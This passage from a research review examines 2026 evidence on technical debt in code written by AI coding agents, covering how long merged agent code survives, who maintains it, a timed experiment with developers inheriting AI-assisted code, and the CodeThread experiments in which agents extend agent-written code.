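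Even a correct repair takes time to review. At the financial data company Bloomberg, an agent system called Pomona sends developers small pull requests that remove dead code and fix violations of coding rules. According to *Pomona* (2026), the developers accepted most of them, but the team limited the system to one a day because people could not review more. At that rate, clearing the 300 flaws with a separate pull request for each would take more than a year. A shortage of reviewers may also partly explain why so many of the flaws in Liu's study remained after nine months, although people may have left them because they did no harm.

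Technical debt may also create extra work for agents. In an exploratory analysis, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found that agents reviewing unhealthy code took more turns and read more material but didn't make more comments. File size may explain the difference, but the company still pays for the extra tokens.

If repair takes less work, that is a better reason to repair early than to ignore the debt. In Fowler's example, five days of tidying wasn't worth doing to save two days on a single feature. If an agent does the tidying and people need one day to review it, the company finishes the feature in five days instead of six and has a tidy program for the next one.

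That calculation depends on the reviewer being able to tell in a day whether the cleaned-up version still does what it should. An agent could merge the billing module's three rounding rules in about a minute, but the engineer would still have to resolve the question about the odd copy before approving the change.

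## How long agents' code lasts after merging, and who changes it

Technical debt creates no extra work for a team until somebody changes the code, so it matters how often agents' code has to change. Liu and colleagues followed only the flaws their tools had flagged, but other researchers have followed every line agents added until a later commit changed or deleted it.

Studies conflict on whether agents' code lasts as long as people's after merging. GitClear's reports of rising churn had raised the worry that AI-written code is disposable, merged quickly and soon rewritten. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested this in *Will It Survive?* and found that agents' lines lasted at least as long as people's. Popescu and colleagues found that people's lines outlasted those of every agent they studied, while Xia and Miller (2026) found no clear difference in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent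 Ends?*

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analyses one body of code in 88 ways to see how much of this conflict comes from the methods. It covers 2,802 pull requests, 1,470 by agents and 1,332 by people, which added 854,139 lines to 215 open-source projects. The projects merged them between December 2024 and July 2025, and the researchers tracked the lines until the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge.

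The study divides the agents into two groups. Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code are human-supervised, because a developer starts and reviews each task. Devin is the only autonomous agent in the data. Its maker describes it as a software engineer that a team can give whole tasks to.

### Survival curves and hazard ratios

A survival curve shows what share of lines remain unchanged at a given time after merging. Because the study ends before most lines change, the curve has to account for lines whose later history is unknown. Suppose an agent adds ten lines to a project on various dates. Two change when they are 20 days old, so the curve drops to 80%. Four others were added late and are still unchanged at 150 days old, when the study ends. One of the four lines observed for longer changes at 200 days, so the curve drops by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. Counting three changed lines out of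 ten would give 70%, but that assumes all four late lines would have stayed unchanged for 200 days.

The hazard is the chance that a line changes in a given period if it has not changed already. The hazard ratio is the hazard for agents' lines divided by the hazard for people's lines, so a ratio below 1 means that agents' code lasts longer. Suppose people's lines have a 1% chance of changing each week, so that 77% of them are left after 26 weeks. With a hazard ratio of 0.8, agents' lines have a 0.8% chance each week and 81% are left. With a ratio of 1.5, 68% are left. If the 95% range around the ratio includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

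In the main data, later commits changed 20.1% of the supervised agents' lines, 21.5% of Devin's and 25.0% of people's. Averaged over the whole period, the hazard ratios were 0.89 for the supervised agents and 0.90 for Devin. In the first month, however, agents' lines changed slightly more often than people's, and the curves crossed after 45 to 60 days. Popescu and colleagues followed code for three weeks at most, which may be one reason agents did worse in their study.

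### What the researchers tracked and counted

A tool that tracks code by line number can record changes that never happened. If an engineer adds a one-line comment at the top of a file, every line below it moves down by one, so the tool finds different text at line 40 and records a change. Rahman and colleagues compared this method with one that follows each line through moves and renamed files. On the same sample, tracking by line number recorded changes to 64.5% of human-written lines, against 29.0% with the other method. When one of the researchers checked 299 lines by hand, only 36% of the changes recorded by line number were real, compared with 99% for the other method.

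The table gives the hazard ratio under this choice and several others. Bold figures have a 95% range that excludes 1.

| How the researchers measured survival | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of lines, followed by line number | **0.77** | 0.99 |
| Same sample, followed through moves and renames | **0.67** | 1.29 |
| All lines, including bundled and generated files | 0.38 | 0.39 |
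| All lines except those files | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Same lines, but each pull request counts equally | **0.72** | 1.19 |
| Same lines, but each block of added lines counts equally | 0.83 | **1.56** |

Counting bundled and generated files greatly exaggerates how well agents' code lasts compared with people's. Many projects store third-party libraries and build output alongside their own code, and replace these files entirely. People's pull requests contained 96% of the lines in such files, most of them in a single file. Including these lines raises the share of people's lines that changed from 25.0% to 46.5%, but the increase mostly reflects how often projects rebuild their output.

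The last three rows use the same code and differ only in the unit they count. The choice matters for Devin because a single pull request to pdfme, a library for producing PDF files, contains 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of everything Devin added. Fewer than 5% of those lines changed, so this one pull request makes Devin's code look durable when every line counts equally. Without it, Devin's ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42, although the 1.42 isn't statistically significant. A team could reasonably want to know how long the bulk of the code lasts, which is measured by counting lines, or how long a typical contribution lasts, which is measured by counting pull requests. The claim "Devin's code lasts longer" is ambiguous unless it specifies the unit.

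### Are the lines independent?

One commit in lingo.dev, a translation tool, restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to make it pass an automated check. In a model that treats lines as independent, this one decision counts as 128 separate pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last.

The standard remedy is to cluster the errors by repository, which means estimating the uncertainty from how much projects differ instead of how much lines differ. The effect is very large here. With independent lines, the 95% range for Devin's ratio of 0.90 runs from 0.88 to 0.91, which looks like firm evidence that its code lasts longer. With clustering the range runs from 0.43 to 1.89, so Devin's lines might change less than half as often as people's or nearly twice as often. (The ranges behind the bold figures above already use clustering.)

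Rahman and colleagues combined the choices in every way their data allowed. For each group of agents, this gave 22 analyses that compared code across all the projects and another 22 that compared agents' code only with people's code in the same project. Each cell below shows how many analyses found that agents' code lasted longer, found no difference, or found that it changed sooner.

| | Lines independent: longer / none / sooner | Clustered by repository: longer / none / sooner |
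|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, across projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, within projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, across projects | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within projects | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

Accounting for clustering cuts the number of cross-project analyses that find Devin's code is changed earlier than people's from 15 to 3. The researchers then shuffled the "Devin" and "human" labels at random 500 times, and about a third of the shuffles produced at least three such findings, so the three are not evidence that Devin's code is short-lived. The results also don't show that it lasts as long as people's, because only 31 projects contained both kinds of code. That was too few for the within-project comparison to reliably detect a difference unless Devin's lines changed at less than a third of the human rate or more than three times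 that rate.

The result for supervised agents is much more consistent. Of their 44 hazard ratios, 42 were below 1, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave as many findings of longer-lasting code. Supervised agents more often create new files and tests, which tend to change less, but this did not explain the strongest within-project result. However, most of the effect comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than people's lines in the same projects. For Codex, Cursor and Claude Code individually, the data can't rule out that their code lasts as long as people's, and Claude Code contributed only 31 pull requests. The analysis also covers only code that reviewers had accepted. Projects reject agents' pull requests more often than people's, so the merged ones may be better than what agents usually submit.

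### Two projects that cancel out

Two of the projects, wandb/weave (a toolkit for building AI applications) and lyqht/mini-qr (a QR code generator), show why it matters whether researchers compare code within a project. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Supervised agents' lines that changed | People's lines that changed |
|---|---|---|
| wandb/weave | 57 of 332 (17.2%) | 276 of 296 (93.2%) |
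| lyqht/mini-qr | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | 14 of 1,068 (1.3%) |
| Both together | 79 of 362 (21.8%) | 290 of 1,364 (21.3%) |

Agents' code changed much less often than people's code in the first project and much more often in the second. Pooling the two projects makes the rates look equal, which would mislead a manager at either company about their own code. Neither project is good evidence about agents in general, since one pull request could account for all 30 of the agents' lines in mini-qr.

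Comparing code within projects also weakens some earlier findings. Rahman and colleagues applied Popescu and colleagues' approach to their own data and found that lines from Devin and Claude Code were less likely than people's to last three weeks. When they compared code only within projects, the only remaining difference was that Copilot's code lasted longer than people's. Kraishan had found less churn in code from Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor than in people's code, but in Rahman and colleagues' data, no agent's churn differed from people's once the analysis allowed for differences between projects.

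### Are more of the changes bug fixes?

Xia and Miller followed agents' and people's code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and compared how soon and why lines changed within each project. Agents' lines changed at about the same rate as people's (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% range 0.85 to 1.45). A team may not mind changing code to add a feature, but a bug fix usually means that something was wrong. Agents' lines had a higher rate of corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes (hazard ratio 1.49, 95% range 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

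This result depends on how the researchers identify bug fixes. Xia and Miller applied rules based on file types, message prefixes such as "fix:" and keywords, and gave unclear cases to a language model. Rules like these can mislabel commits. The message of the commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines began "fix: update PHP SDK code style", so Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules classed it as a bug fix, but two of the three language models they tried classed it as an improvement.

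A repeat of Xia and Miller's analysis on different data found a ratio for corrective changes of 0.68 when keywords were applied first and 1.37 when language models sorted the changes. Neither figure was statistically significant. The language models' sorting is more credible because they agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, while the keyword rules did much worse. The 1.37 is also close to the original 1.49. Xia and Miller's own rules matched a person's labels almost perfectly on a sample of 100 commits, so they may be far better than the rules used in the repeat. The repeat therefore makes the original finding uncertain but does not refute it.

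*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to the agents' files and 16.8% of those to people's files. The most common reason for changing an agent's file was to add a feature. An automatic classifier with a precision of about 78% labelled the commits, so classification errors could explain the difference in bug fixes.

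In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that edited the same files as an earlier one within 30 days, then had people and a language model check whether each repaired the earlier change. Such repairs followed 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's.

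That figure may be too high because the search covered only pull requests in the AIDev dataset. The dataset has about eight human pull requests per project for the first half of 2025, and popular projects surely received more. Since people make most of the repairs to human-written code, the search would have missed more repairs to that code than to agents' code. Agents' code probably does need somewhat more bug fixes, as two studies found, but the evidence is weaker than either study suggests.

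Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a person's commit the following month was corrective were about 9% higher. Projects that merged more pull requests without review also tended to replace agents' lines faster relative to people's. That link only just reached statistical significance, and the six project characteristics they examined together explained 6% of the variation between projects.

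These repairs are a real expense, but like the correctness flaws in Liu's study, they mostly concern defects rather than technical debt.

### Who makes the changes?

People do most of the later work on agents' code, judging by the names on the commits. Rahman and colleagues identified 2,070 commits that were the first to change a line an agent had written, and people made 1,816 of them (87.7%). Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83.2% of later commits to files that agents had created.

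When an agent changed merged code that an agent had written, it was nearly always the same agent. Devin usually made its changes within days, and in a sample of 20 such commits, 14 continued the original task or started the next in a series of similar ones. Copilot typically made its changes after six weeks, mostly for new work.

In two studies, agents made a much larger share of the changes to agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made 69.6% of the verified repairs to their own pull requests, and people made 27.4%. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines and a similar share of the bug fixes.

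Some of the gap arises because most later commits are not repairs, so an agent could fix most of its own bugs while people do nearly everything else. The search for repairs would also have missed many that people made, for the same reason as before. Rahman and colleagues tried counting lines or pull requests instead of commits, and periods as short as a week, but people always made most of the changes. The agents' share was highest for pull requests that changed Devin's code within a week, at 30% or 38% depending on the counting method.

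Their method may undercount agents' changes, though. They mainly used the account behind each commit to identify who made it, and Codex's commits normally appear under the developer's name, which is why Sawada's team left Codex out. Copilot made 151 of the 166 changes by agents to supervised agents' code, even though Codex had contributed just as many pull requests, so some of the work credited to people was probably Codex's. This matters less for Devin, which has its own account, and people still made 85.7% of the commits that changed Devin's code.

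Timing could explain much of the remaining difference. Rahman's data end in December 2025, while Xia and Miller's run five months longer and include only projects that used agents regularly. Agents may have taken on more of the maintenance since December 2025, and if so, "almost nine in ten" describes 2025 better than late 2026.

### Sound code or avoided code

The billing module from the start of this report would look durable in a survival study because nobody changed it for eight months. If the engineer decides that the third copy of the rounding rule is too risky to touch, that line will last even longer and look even more durable, but it will have lasted because she was unsure whether she could change it safely.

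Sawada and colleagues found that agents' files received about half as many commits as people's in the first month, but they caution that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may not be in use. Code can also last because nobody has found its bugs yet. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, since bug fixes made up a similar share of the commits that changed agents' code and people's code. However, they sorted those commits by keyword, and the later study gives good reason to distrust that method.

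Whether code changes also has a lot to do with which file it is in. The earlier study tried to predict which files in agents' pull requests would change again. A simple model that used only each file's size and recent changes had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for models that used the code itself. A file that has changed a lot recently will probably change again soon, even if the agent's code in it is well written.

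The interest on technical debt depends on how often people change the code and on how much longer each change takes because of the debt. A survival study can measure only the first, and none of these studies timed the changes. Suppose a team changes its agents' code 20% less often than its own code, but each change takes 50% longer. The team then spends 20% more time changing the agents' code, even though that code looks better on a survival curve.

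## An experiment with 151 developers who extended or inherited AI-assisted code

In *Echoes of AI*, published in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2026, Borg and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted code takes people longer to change by timing developers as they changed it. They ran the experiment from October 2024 to January 2025. They found no difference in time between developers who inherited AI-assisted code and those who inherited code written without AI, but the experiment was too small to detect a moderate difference.

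In this experiment, developers changed a program they had never seen, and the researchers recorded how long it took. This measures interest more directly than a complexity score, which can only suggest where interest might arise, or the Cursor study, which inferred it from the number of lines that whole projects added. The researchers randomly assigned each developer code written with or without AI, so fast and slow developers were equally likely to end up in either group. Code written without AI also carries debt, so the experiment measures only the difference in interest between the two kinds of code.

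The experiment measured only people's time, but that is still a large part of the work of maintaining AI-written code. When Rahman and colleagues tracked later changes to code written by agents, they found that people made most of them.

### One recipe program, two changes

The developers worked on RecipeFinder, a web application of about 2,000 lines of Java in 47 files. Consultants at the software company Equal Experts had built it with some deliberate flaws. Each developer played a consultant hired by a recipe business that was unhappy with its previous supplier and wanted code that was "easy to read and maintain".

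In phase 1, developers added a filter for a recipe's total time and fixed a bug that the researchers had planted. In phase 2, new developers took over the resulting code and added a filter for the cost per serving. Both tasks involved the same search method, so the second developer had to work directly on the first developer's code.

Of 449 volunteers, 151 submitted a solution that passed the tests, and about 95% of those were professional programmers. In phase 1, people who liked AI assistants used them and produced 39 solutions, while others worked without AI and produced 37. Grouping people by preference made cheating less likely, but it meant phase 1 was not a randomised comparison. In phase 2, 40 developers inherited AI-assisted code and 35 inherited unassisted code, and none of them were allowed to use AI.

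The team had described this design in a registered report, *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2024).

### Faster the first time, no clear difference the second

In phase 1, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter for developers who used AI. For habitual users, the reduction was 55.9% according to the paper's abstract and about 60% according to its detailed results, with a 95% range from 31% to 77%. Some of the reduction could be due to differences between the developers who chose to use AI and those who did not.

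The next table gives the phase 2 results, with 95% ranges in brackets. Test coverage is the share of the program's lines that its tests run.

| | Inherited AI-assisted code | Inherited unassisted code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes (106 to 180) | 173 minutes (118 to 210) | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 (8.43 to 8.54) | 8.44 (8.39 to 8.49) | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
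| Median test coverage | 70% (69.5 to 71) | 70% (69 to 74) | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 (3.77 to 4.12) | 4.06 (3.88 to 4.24) | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 37-minute gap is small compared with the spread in individual times, which ranged from under half an hour to 13 hours. A randomly chosen developer with AI-assisted code would have finished before a randomly chosen developer from the other group about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected if there were no difference.

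The CodeHealth result is a weak test of quality because the score averages over the whole program. The typical phase 2 developer changed only four files, so most of the average comes from code the developer never touched.

Developers who inherited AI-assisted code introduced or worsened two code smells more often than the others. Of the 40 who inherited it, 55% made an already complex method worse, compared with 31% of the 35 others. Seven of the 40 introduced an overlong condition, compared with one of the 35. Typically, the inherited code checked in one place whether the user had entered a search word and a time, and the second developer added cost to the same check. This is one way debt can spread, since extending the existing structure was easier than replacing it.

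Other smells showed the opposite pattern. Developers with AI-assisted code more often removed a complex method altogether (20% against 9%) and less often passed long lists of plain numbers and text between methods. Borg and colleagues compared 18 such changes, so a few gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

### What the Bayesian analysis adds

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if AI made no difference. It can't give the probability that AI-assisted code slowed people down, which a manager would want to know. Bayesian analysis can give that probability, but it needs a prior, which states how likely each size of effect seemed before the experiment. Combining the prior with the data gives an updated set of probabilities, called the posterior.

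The researchers' model also adjusted for the first developer's skill in Java and habitual use of AI, and for whether the second developer had taken breaks. With a neutral prior, it estimated that second developers took 12.6% less time to change a habitual AI user's code. The 95% range was from 46% less time to 33% more, and the probability of any time saving was 76%.

The team then repeated the calculation with a pessimist's prior and an optimist's prior. The pessimist's prior centres on later changes taking about 73% longer and implies a 97% chance of some slowdown. The data lower that chance to about 61%. The optimist starts out equally sure that AI saves time and remains more than 95% sure after seeing the data. Borg and colleagues describe this as a failed sensitivity analysis, because the data are too weak to bring the two into agreement.

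The evidence for a difference in CodeHealth was stronger. Code that a habitual AI user had worked on in phase 1 scored 0.10 points higher after phase 2 (95% range 0.02 to 0.19), whichever prior the researchers used. But this code had already scored 0.13 points higher at the end of phase 1, and the second developers left most of it unchanged. The result shows that the advantage lasted through one change by another developer, but it doesn't show that the advantage saved that developer any work.

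An average can also rise because a program has grown. The two developers who added the most code in phase 1 had the highest CodeHealth scores. One of them added 10,788 lines to a program of about 2,000, and roughly 90% of the new lines were comments, tests and a library for styling web pages. Clean additions raise the average even if the old code has not improved, and they give the next developer more to look through.

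### How much harm the experiment could have missed

The researchers wanted 128 developers in phase 2 and got 75. With 75, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. A slowdown that large would make the average developer with AI-assisted code slower than about three quarters of the other group. The chance of detection was 57% for a difference of half a standard deviation and 17% for a fifth.

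The data are compatible with AI-assisted code taking 38 minutes longer, which is 22% of the other group's median time. The Bayesian range reaches 33%. The experiment is good evidence against a doubling of the work, but not against an increase of a fifth or even a third. It would almost certainly have detected an increase in time as large as the 124% that Tornhill and Borg found for files in CodeHealth's alert band, but RecipeFinder's average score, which began at 8.3, doesn't suggest code that bad.

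A 20% slowdown in later changes could cancel the time saved by using AI. Suppose a feature takes three hours without AI and 30.7% less with it, a saving of 55 minutes. If each later three-hour change then took 20% longer, two changes would take 72 extra minutes, more than the time saved. For comparison, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite research by Besker and others in which developers wasted an average of 23% of their time on technical debt of all kinds.

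The slowdown on the inherited code itself could be even larger, because much of the recorded time was spent on other things. Many participants had to learn modern Java or set up their computers. One developer spent an hour and a half on phase 2 but thought the code changes had probably taken less than five minutes. If the typical developer spent only an hour of the 173 minutes reading and changing the inherited code, 38 more minutes would be a 63% increase.

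Estimated completion times add to the uncertainty. Nearly half of the 151 participants did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers replaced 67 of the recorded times with the participants' own estimates. Random assignment should spread the errors in these estimates evenly between the groups in phase 2, but it can't remove them.

The 75 solutions in phase 2 came from only 51 phase 1 programs, because some programs went to two or more developers. A confusing program would slow down everyone who inherited it, so those developers' results are not independent. Neither analysis here accounts for this, so the true ranges are probably somewhat wider. Survival studies have the same problem when they treat lines from one project as independent.

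Finally, two thirds of the people set aside for phase 2 never submitted a valid solution. If confusing code made some of them give up, their difficulties don't appear in the completion times.

### What the null result can support

The result applies most directly to small changes in small programs. RecipeFinder has little architecture to damage, and each program was handed to a new developer only once. The experiment could not have shown extra maintenance work that builds up over years or comes from dependencies between the parts of a large system.

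It also applies to the assistants of 2024. GitHub Copilot was the most common, followed by ChatGPT and Cursor. The researchers saw nobody hand the entire task to an autonomous agent, although one participant let the assistant Cline do most of the work and another felt "more like a product manager than a programmer". Most of the developers who used an assistant probably still understood the code they submitted.

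The phase 1 developers' understanding of their code may have made it better, even though the second developers could not ask them about it. Someone who understands the code can delete a pointless step or notice that two copies of a rule differ. People seem to know AI-assisted code less well than their own. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 participants found 88.5% of the changes planted in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. If an agent writes a whole module and nobody reads it closely, the next developer may inherit problems that the phase 1 developers would have caught.

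Commercial interests are a smaller concern. Borg works for CodeScene, and three other authors are consultants at Equal Experts, which offers AI-accelerated software delivery. The completion times don't depend on CodeScene's CodeHealth score, and the team published its plan beforehand and its data afterwards. The conflict matters more for the CodeHealth advantage among habitual users, and for the paper's advice that companies use tools to monitor the quality of incoming code, since CodeScene sells such a tool.

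The software consultant James Shore argues in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* that even if AI-assisted code is no harder to change, a team could still have more maintenance because it has more code. In Shore's model, each month of programming creates ten days of maintenance in the following year and five days in each year after that. If a three-year-old team doubles its output with AI, and the same amount of code needs as much maintenance as before, the team's productivity returns to its old level after 19 months.

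The figures are illustrative, and the team would have slowed down without AI as well, so AI would leave it worse off later than they suggest. But the argument shows how this experiment and the Cursor study could both be right. An individual file might be as easy to change as before while the amount of code slows down the project as a whole.

The result counts against one of the debt metaphor's six claims, that later changes take extra work (the "interest"), at least for code that people wrote with 2024 assistants. It is good evidence that such code doesn't take the next person far more work to change, but weak evidence that it takes no extra work. Phase 1 supports the claim that there is an immediate gain. A gain with no extra work later would be a saving rather than a debt. The experiment did not test whether anyone chose the debt, could state the principal, repaid it, or put their understanding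 into the code.

### What a repeat with 2026 agents would need

Borg and colleagues call for replications with coding agents, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published one with human maintainers. Two 2026 papers, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (on CodeThread) and *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, examine later changes to agents' code, but agents make those changes. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a laboratory experiment, people changed an unfamiliar program of 35,000 lines, about 17 times the size of RecipeFinder. The experiment compared developers with and without access to ChatGPT, rather than AI-written code with human code, but it shows that a replication could use a much larger program.

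Developers who will work without AI are now hard to find. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had this problem in an experiment that began in August 2025, in which it randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

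A repeat of the experiment should therefore let half of the second developers use an agent and ask the other half to work without one. The researchers could then compare developers who inherit an agent's code with developers who inherit a person's code under both conditions. They would have to record working time separately from elapsed time, since some of METR's participants worked on something else while their agents ran and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. They would also need to count the agents' tokens, since time measurements alone could miss how much computing a change used.

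Agents would make the first phase easier. They could write a different program for each developer in the second phase, so that no single confusing program would affect the results much. The researchers might be able to reuse the 37 unassisted solutions from 2024 as a comparison, instead of looking for people who still write code without AI. People should carefully review some of the agents' programs but not others, to test whether an author's understanding makes a difference to the next developer.

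The report of the experiment should identify the agents precisely. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) examines 325 experiments with agentic coding tools and gives the example of a study that omitted its date and the version of its harness, the software through which a model acts as an agent. Without those details, a reader in 2027 could not tell which generation of tools the study tested.

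The largest obstacle is recruiting enough developers. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 790 second developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If only a third finish, as in 2024, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,400. Paying 790 developers for three hours each, at the $50 to $150 an hour that METR has paid, would cost about $120,000 to $360,000. A cheaper design would have each developer change two programs, one written by an agent and one by a person, in random order. Differences in how fast people work would then largely cancel out, so the study would need far fewer developers.

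## Agents building on agents' code: CodeThread and SlopCodeBench

Researchers can study maintenance without recruiting people by having agents attempt thousands of changes to agent-written code and counting how many pass the tests. In two such experiments from 2026, the agents' success rate was five or six percentage points lower on agent-written code than on human-written code. Complexity scores did not predict which changes would fail.

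These experiments measure a different kind of interest on technical debt than Borg and colleagues did when they timed developers. Confusing code usually takes a person longer to change. An agent may instead finish in about the usual time with a change that doesn't work, which somebody then has to find and fix.

### Turning one task into two

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, from June 2026, describes CodeThread, a method for building such experiments from existing benchmarks. One of these, SWE-Bench Verified, is a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects. Each task consists of the project's code from just before the developers fixed the bug, a description of the bug, and tests that show whether a new fix works.

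The researchers first delete the bodies of the functions involved in the task, leaving only their names and inputs. A language model that has seen the deleted code describes what each function should do, and an agent rewrites the functions from that description. This gives two versions of the project, one with the developers' functions and one with the agent's. The same agent then tries to fix the original bug in each version. The bug, the tests and the agent are the same both times, so a consistent difference in success should come from the functions.

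The researchers kept an agent's version only if it passed every test that the developers' version passed. It also had to fail the tests for the bug, because passing them would mean the agent had already done the second task by accident. As far as the tests could show, both versions worked equally well. On SWE-Bench Verified, these conditions left 186 to 233 of the 441 tasks, depending on the model.

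CodeThread started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. The tasks included bug fixes, new features and refactoring. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all run in the same agent software. The table covers the 406 tasks that remained for all four models. It shows the success rate on agent code minus the rate on human code, in percentage points. The last row is calculated from the paper's percentages.

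| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (99 tasks) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| **All 406 tasks** | **−6.2** | **0.0** | **−9.6** | **−6.2** |

The largest drop was 13.1 points, or 34 of 259 tasks, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench is only two of 16 tasks, and Claude's gain there is one task. Overall, GPT-5 solved 187 tasks from either starting point, so the disadvantage does not hold for every model.

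The four models' average success rate fell from 51% on human code to 46% on agent code. The drop was largest for refactoring tasks, at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at about 4.

### Which differences went with failure

To find out what was wrong with the agents' code, the researchers looked at the 454 cases in which an agent succeeded when building on one version and failed when building on the other. These cases come from all the tasks that remained for each model, not just the 406. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 64.3% of them and only on the agent code in 35.7%.

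Luck probably accounts for many of these cases. Each agent had one attempt per version, and an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next even if the code is identical. If the 162 cases where the agent succeeded only on agent code were mostly luck, a similar number of the 292 where it succeeded only on human code probably were too. That would leave about 130 cases that reflect a real disadvantage of building on agent code.

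The researchers then used logistic regression on the 405 cases with complete data. This method estimated how each feature of the code changed the odds that the agent succeeded only on the human code, while the other features stayed the same. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. An odds ratio of 1.83 would raise odds of 3 to 2 (a 60% chance) to about 5.5 to 2 (73%).

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% range |
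|---|---|---|
| **Agent's first step compared with the human version** | | |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| Lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Altered input checks or error handling | **1.83** | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| **Other features** | | |
| More lines after the second step on agent code than on human code | **1.88** | 1.02 to 3.46 |
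| Easier task, judged by the other models' success | **1.42** | 1.12 to 1.78 |

None of the four standard measures of the first step helped to predict the outcome. The ranges are wide enough to hide a moderate effect, especially since a regression has trouble separating measures that tend to rise and fall together. But the measures also had nearly the same distribution in cases that favoured human code as in cases that favoured agent code.

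Extra lines in the second step may be a symptom of trouble, since an agent that has misunderstood the code may write more. Altered checks are more informative because they were present before the second task began. A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, identified them by comparing the two versions. A manual review of 50 of its labels found that 48 were right about whether the difference concerned input checks or error handling. With labels from a second model, the odds ratio was 1.70.

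### A missing price that becomes zero

Suppose the deleted function works out one line of an invoice. In Python, the two versions might look like this:

```
# Developer's version
def line_total(prices, product, quantity):
    price = prices[product]
    return price * quantity

# Agent's version
def line_total(prices, product, quantity):
    price = prices.get(product, 0)
    return price * quantity
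```

If a product is missing from the price list, the developer's version stops with an error, while the agent's version uses a price of zero. The existing tests include only products that have prices, so both versions pass. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 1, a cognitive complexity of 0 and the same number of lines. The agent's version has a slightly higher Halstead volume because it contains a few more symbols.

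The second task is to hold an invoice for review if it contains an unknown product. An agent writes code that calls `line_total` and holds the invoice if the call raises an error. This works with the developer's version of `line_total`, but the agent's version never raises an error, so the customer gets the product for free and the new test fails.

The real cases are similar. In one, a C function for managing a cluster of servers returned zero to signal failure to the code that called it. For certain error messages, the agent's version printed the error and carried on. The agent left this unchanged in the second step, and the test failed. The most common flaw Liu and colleagues found, code that catches every error, can do the same kind of damage.

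The zero price fits the definition of technical debt better than many flaws that static analysis reports. It does no harm until a change depends on the missing error, and that change then takes extra work. Once somebody has found the problem, the principal is tiny because the repair is one line.

However, altered behaviour explains only a minority of the failures. DeepSeek-V4 Pro also examined 262 cases in which the agent had succeeded only on human code and the two first versions differed by more than style. It traced the failing test to the difference in 54 cases (20.6%) and judged the failure unrelated in 195. The whole regression has a low McFadden R² of 0.069, where 0 means that the features add nothing to the prediction, but no regression could predict the outcomes well if most of them were due to chance.

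A more basic problem with the comparison is that the developers wrote their functions with full knowledge of the project, while the agent had to reconstruct them from a description that may have left something out. A person who rewrote `line_total` from an incomplete description might also have used zero. The models may also have seen the developers' code in training, which would make that code easier for them to work on. CodeThread therefore shows that agents' reconstructions are a somewhat worse starting point than the originals, but doesn't establish that agents write less maintainable code than people would in the same position.

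The experiment also stops after two steps, and no person does the second one. The researchers considered having people do it but would have needed too many developers.

### When the earlier work is already broken

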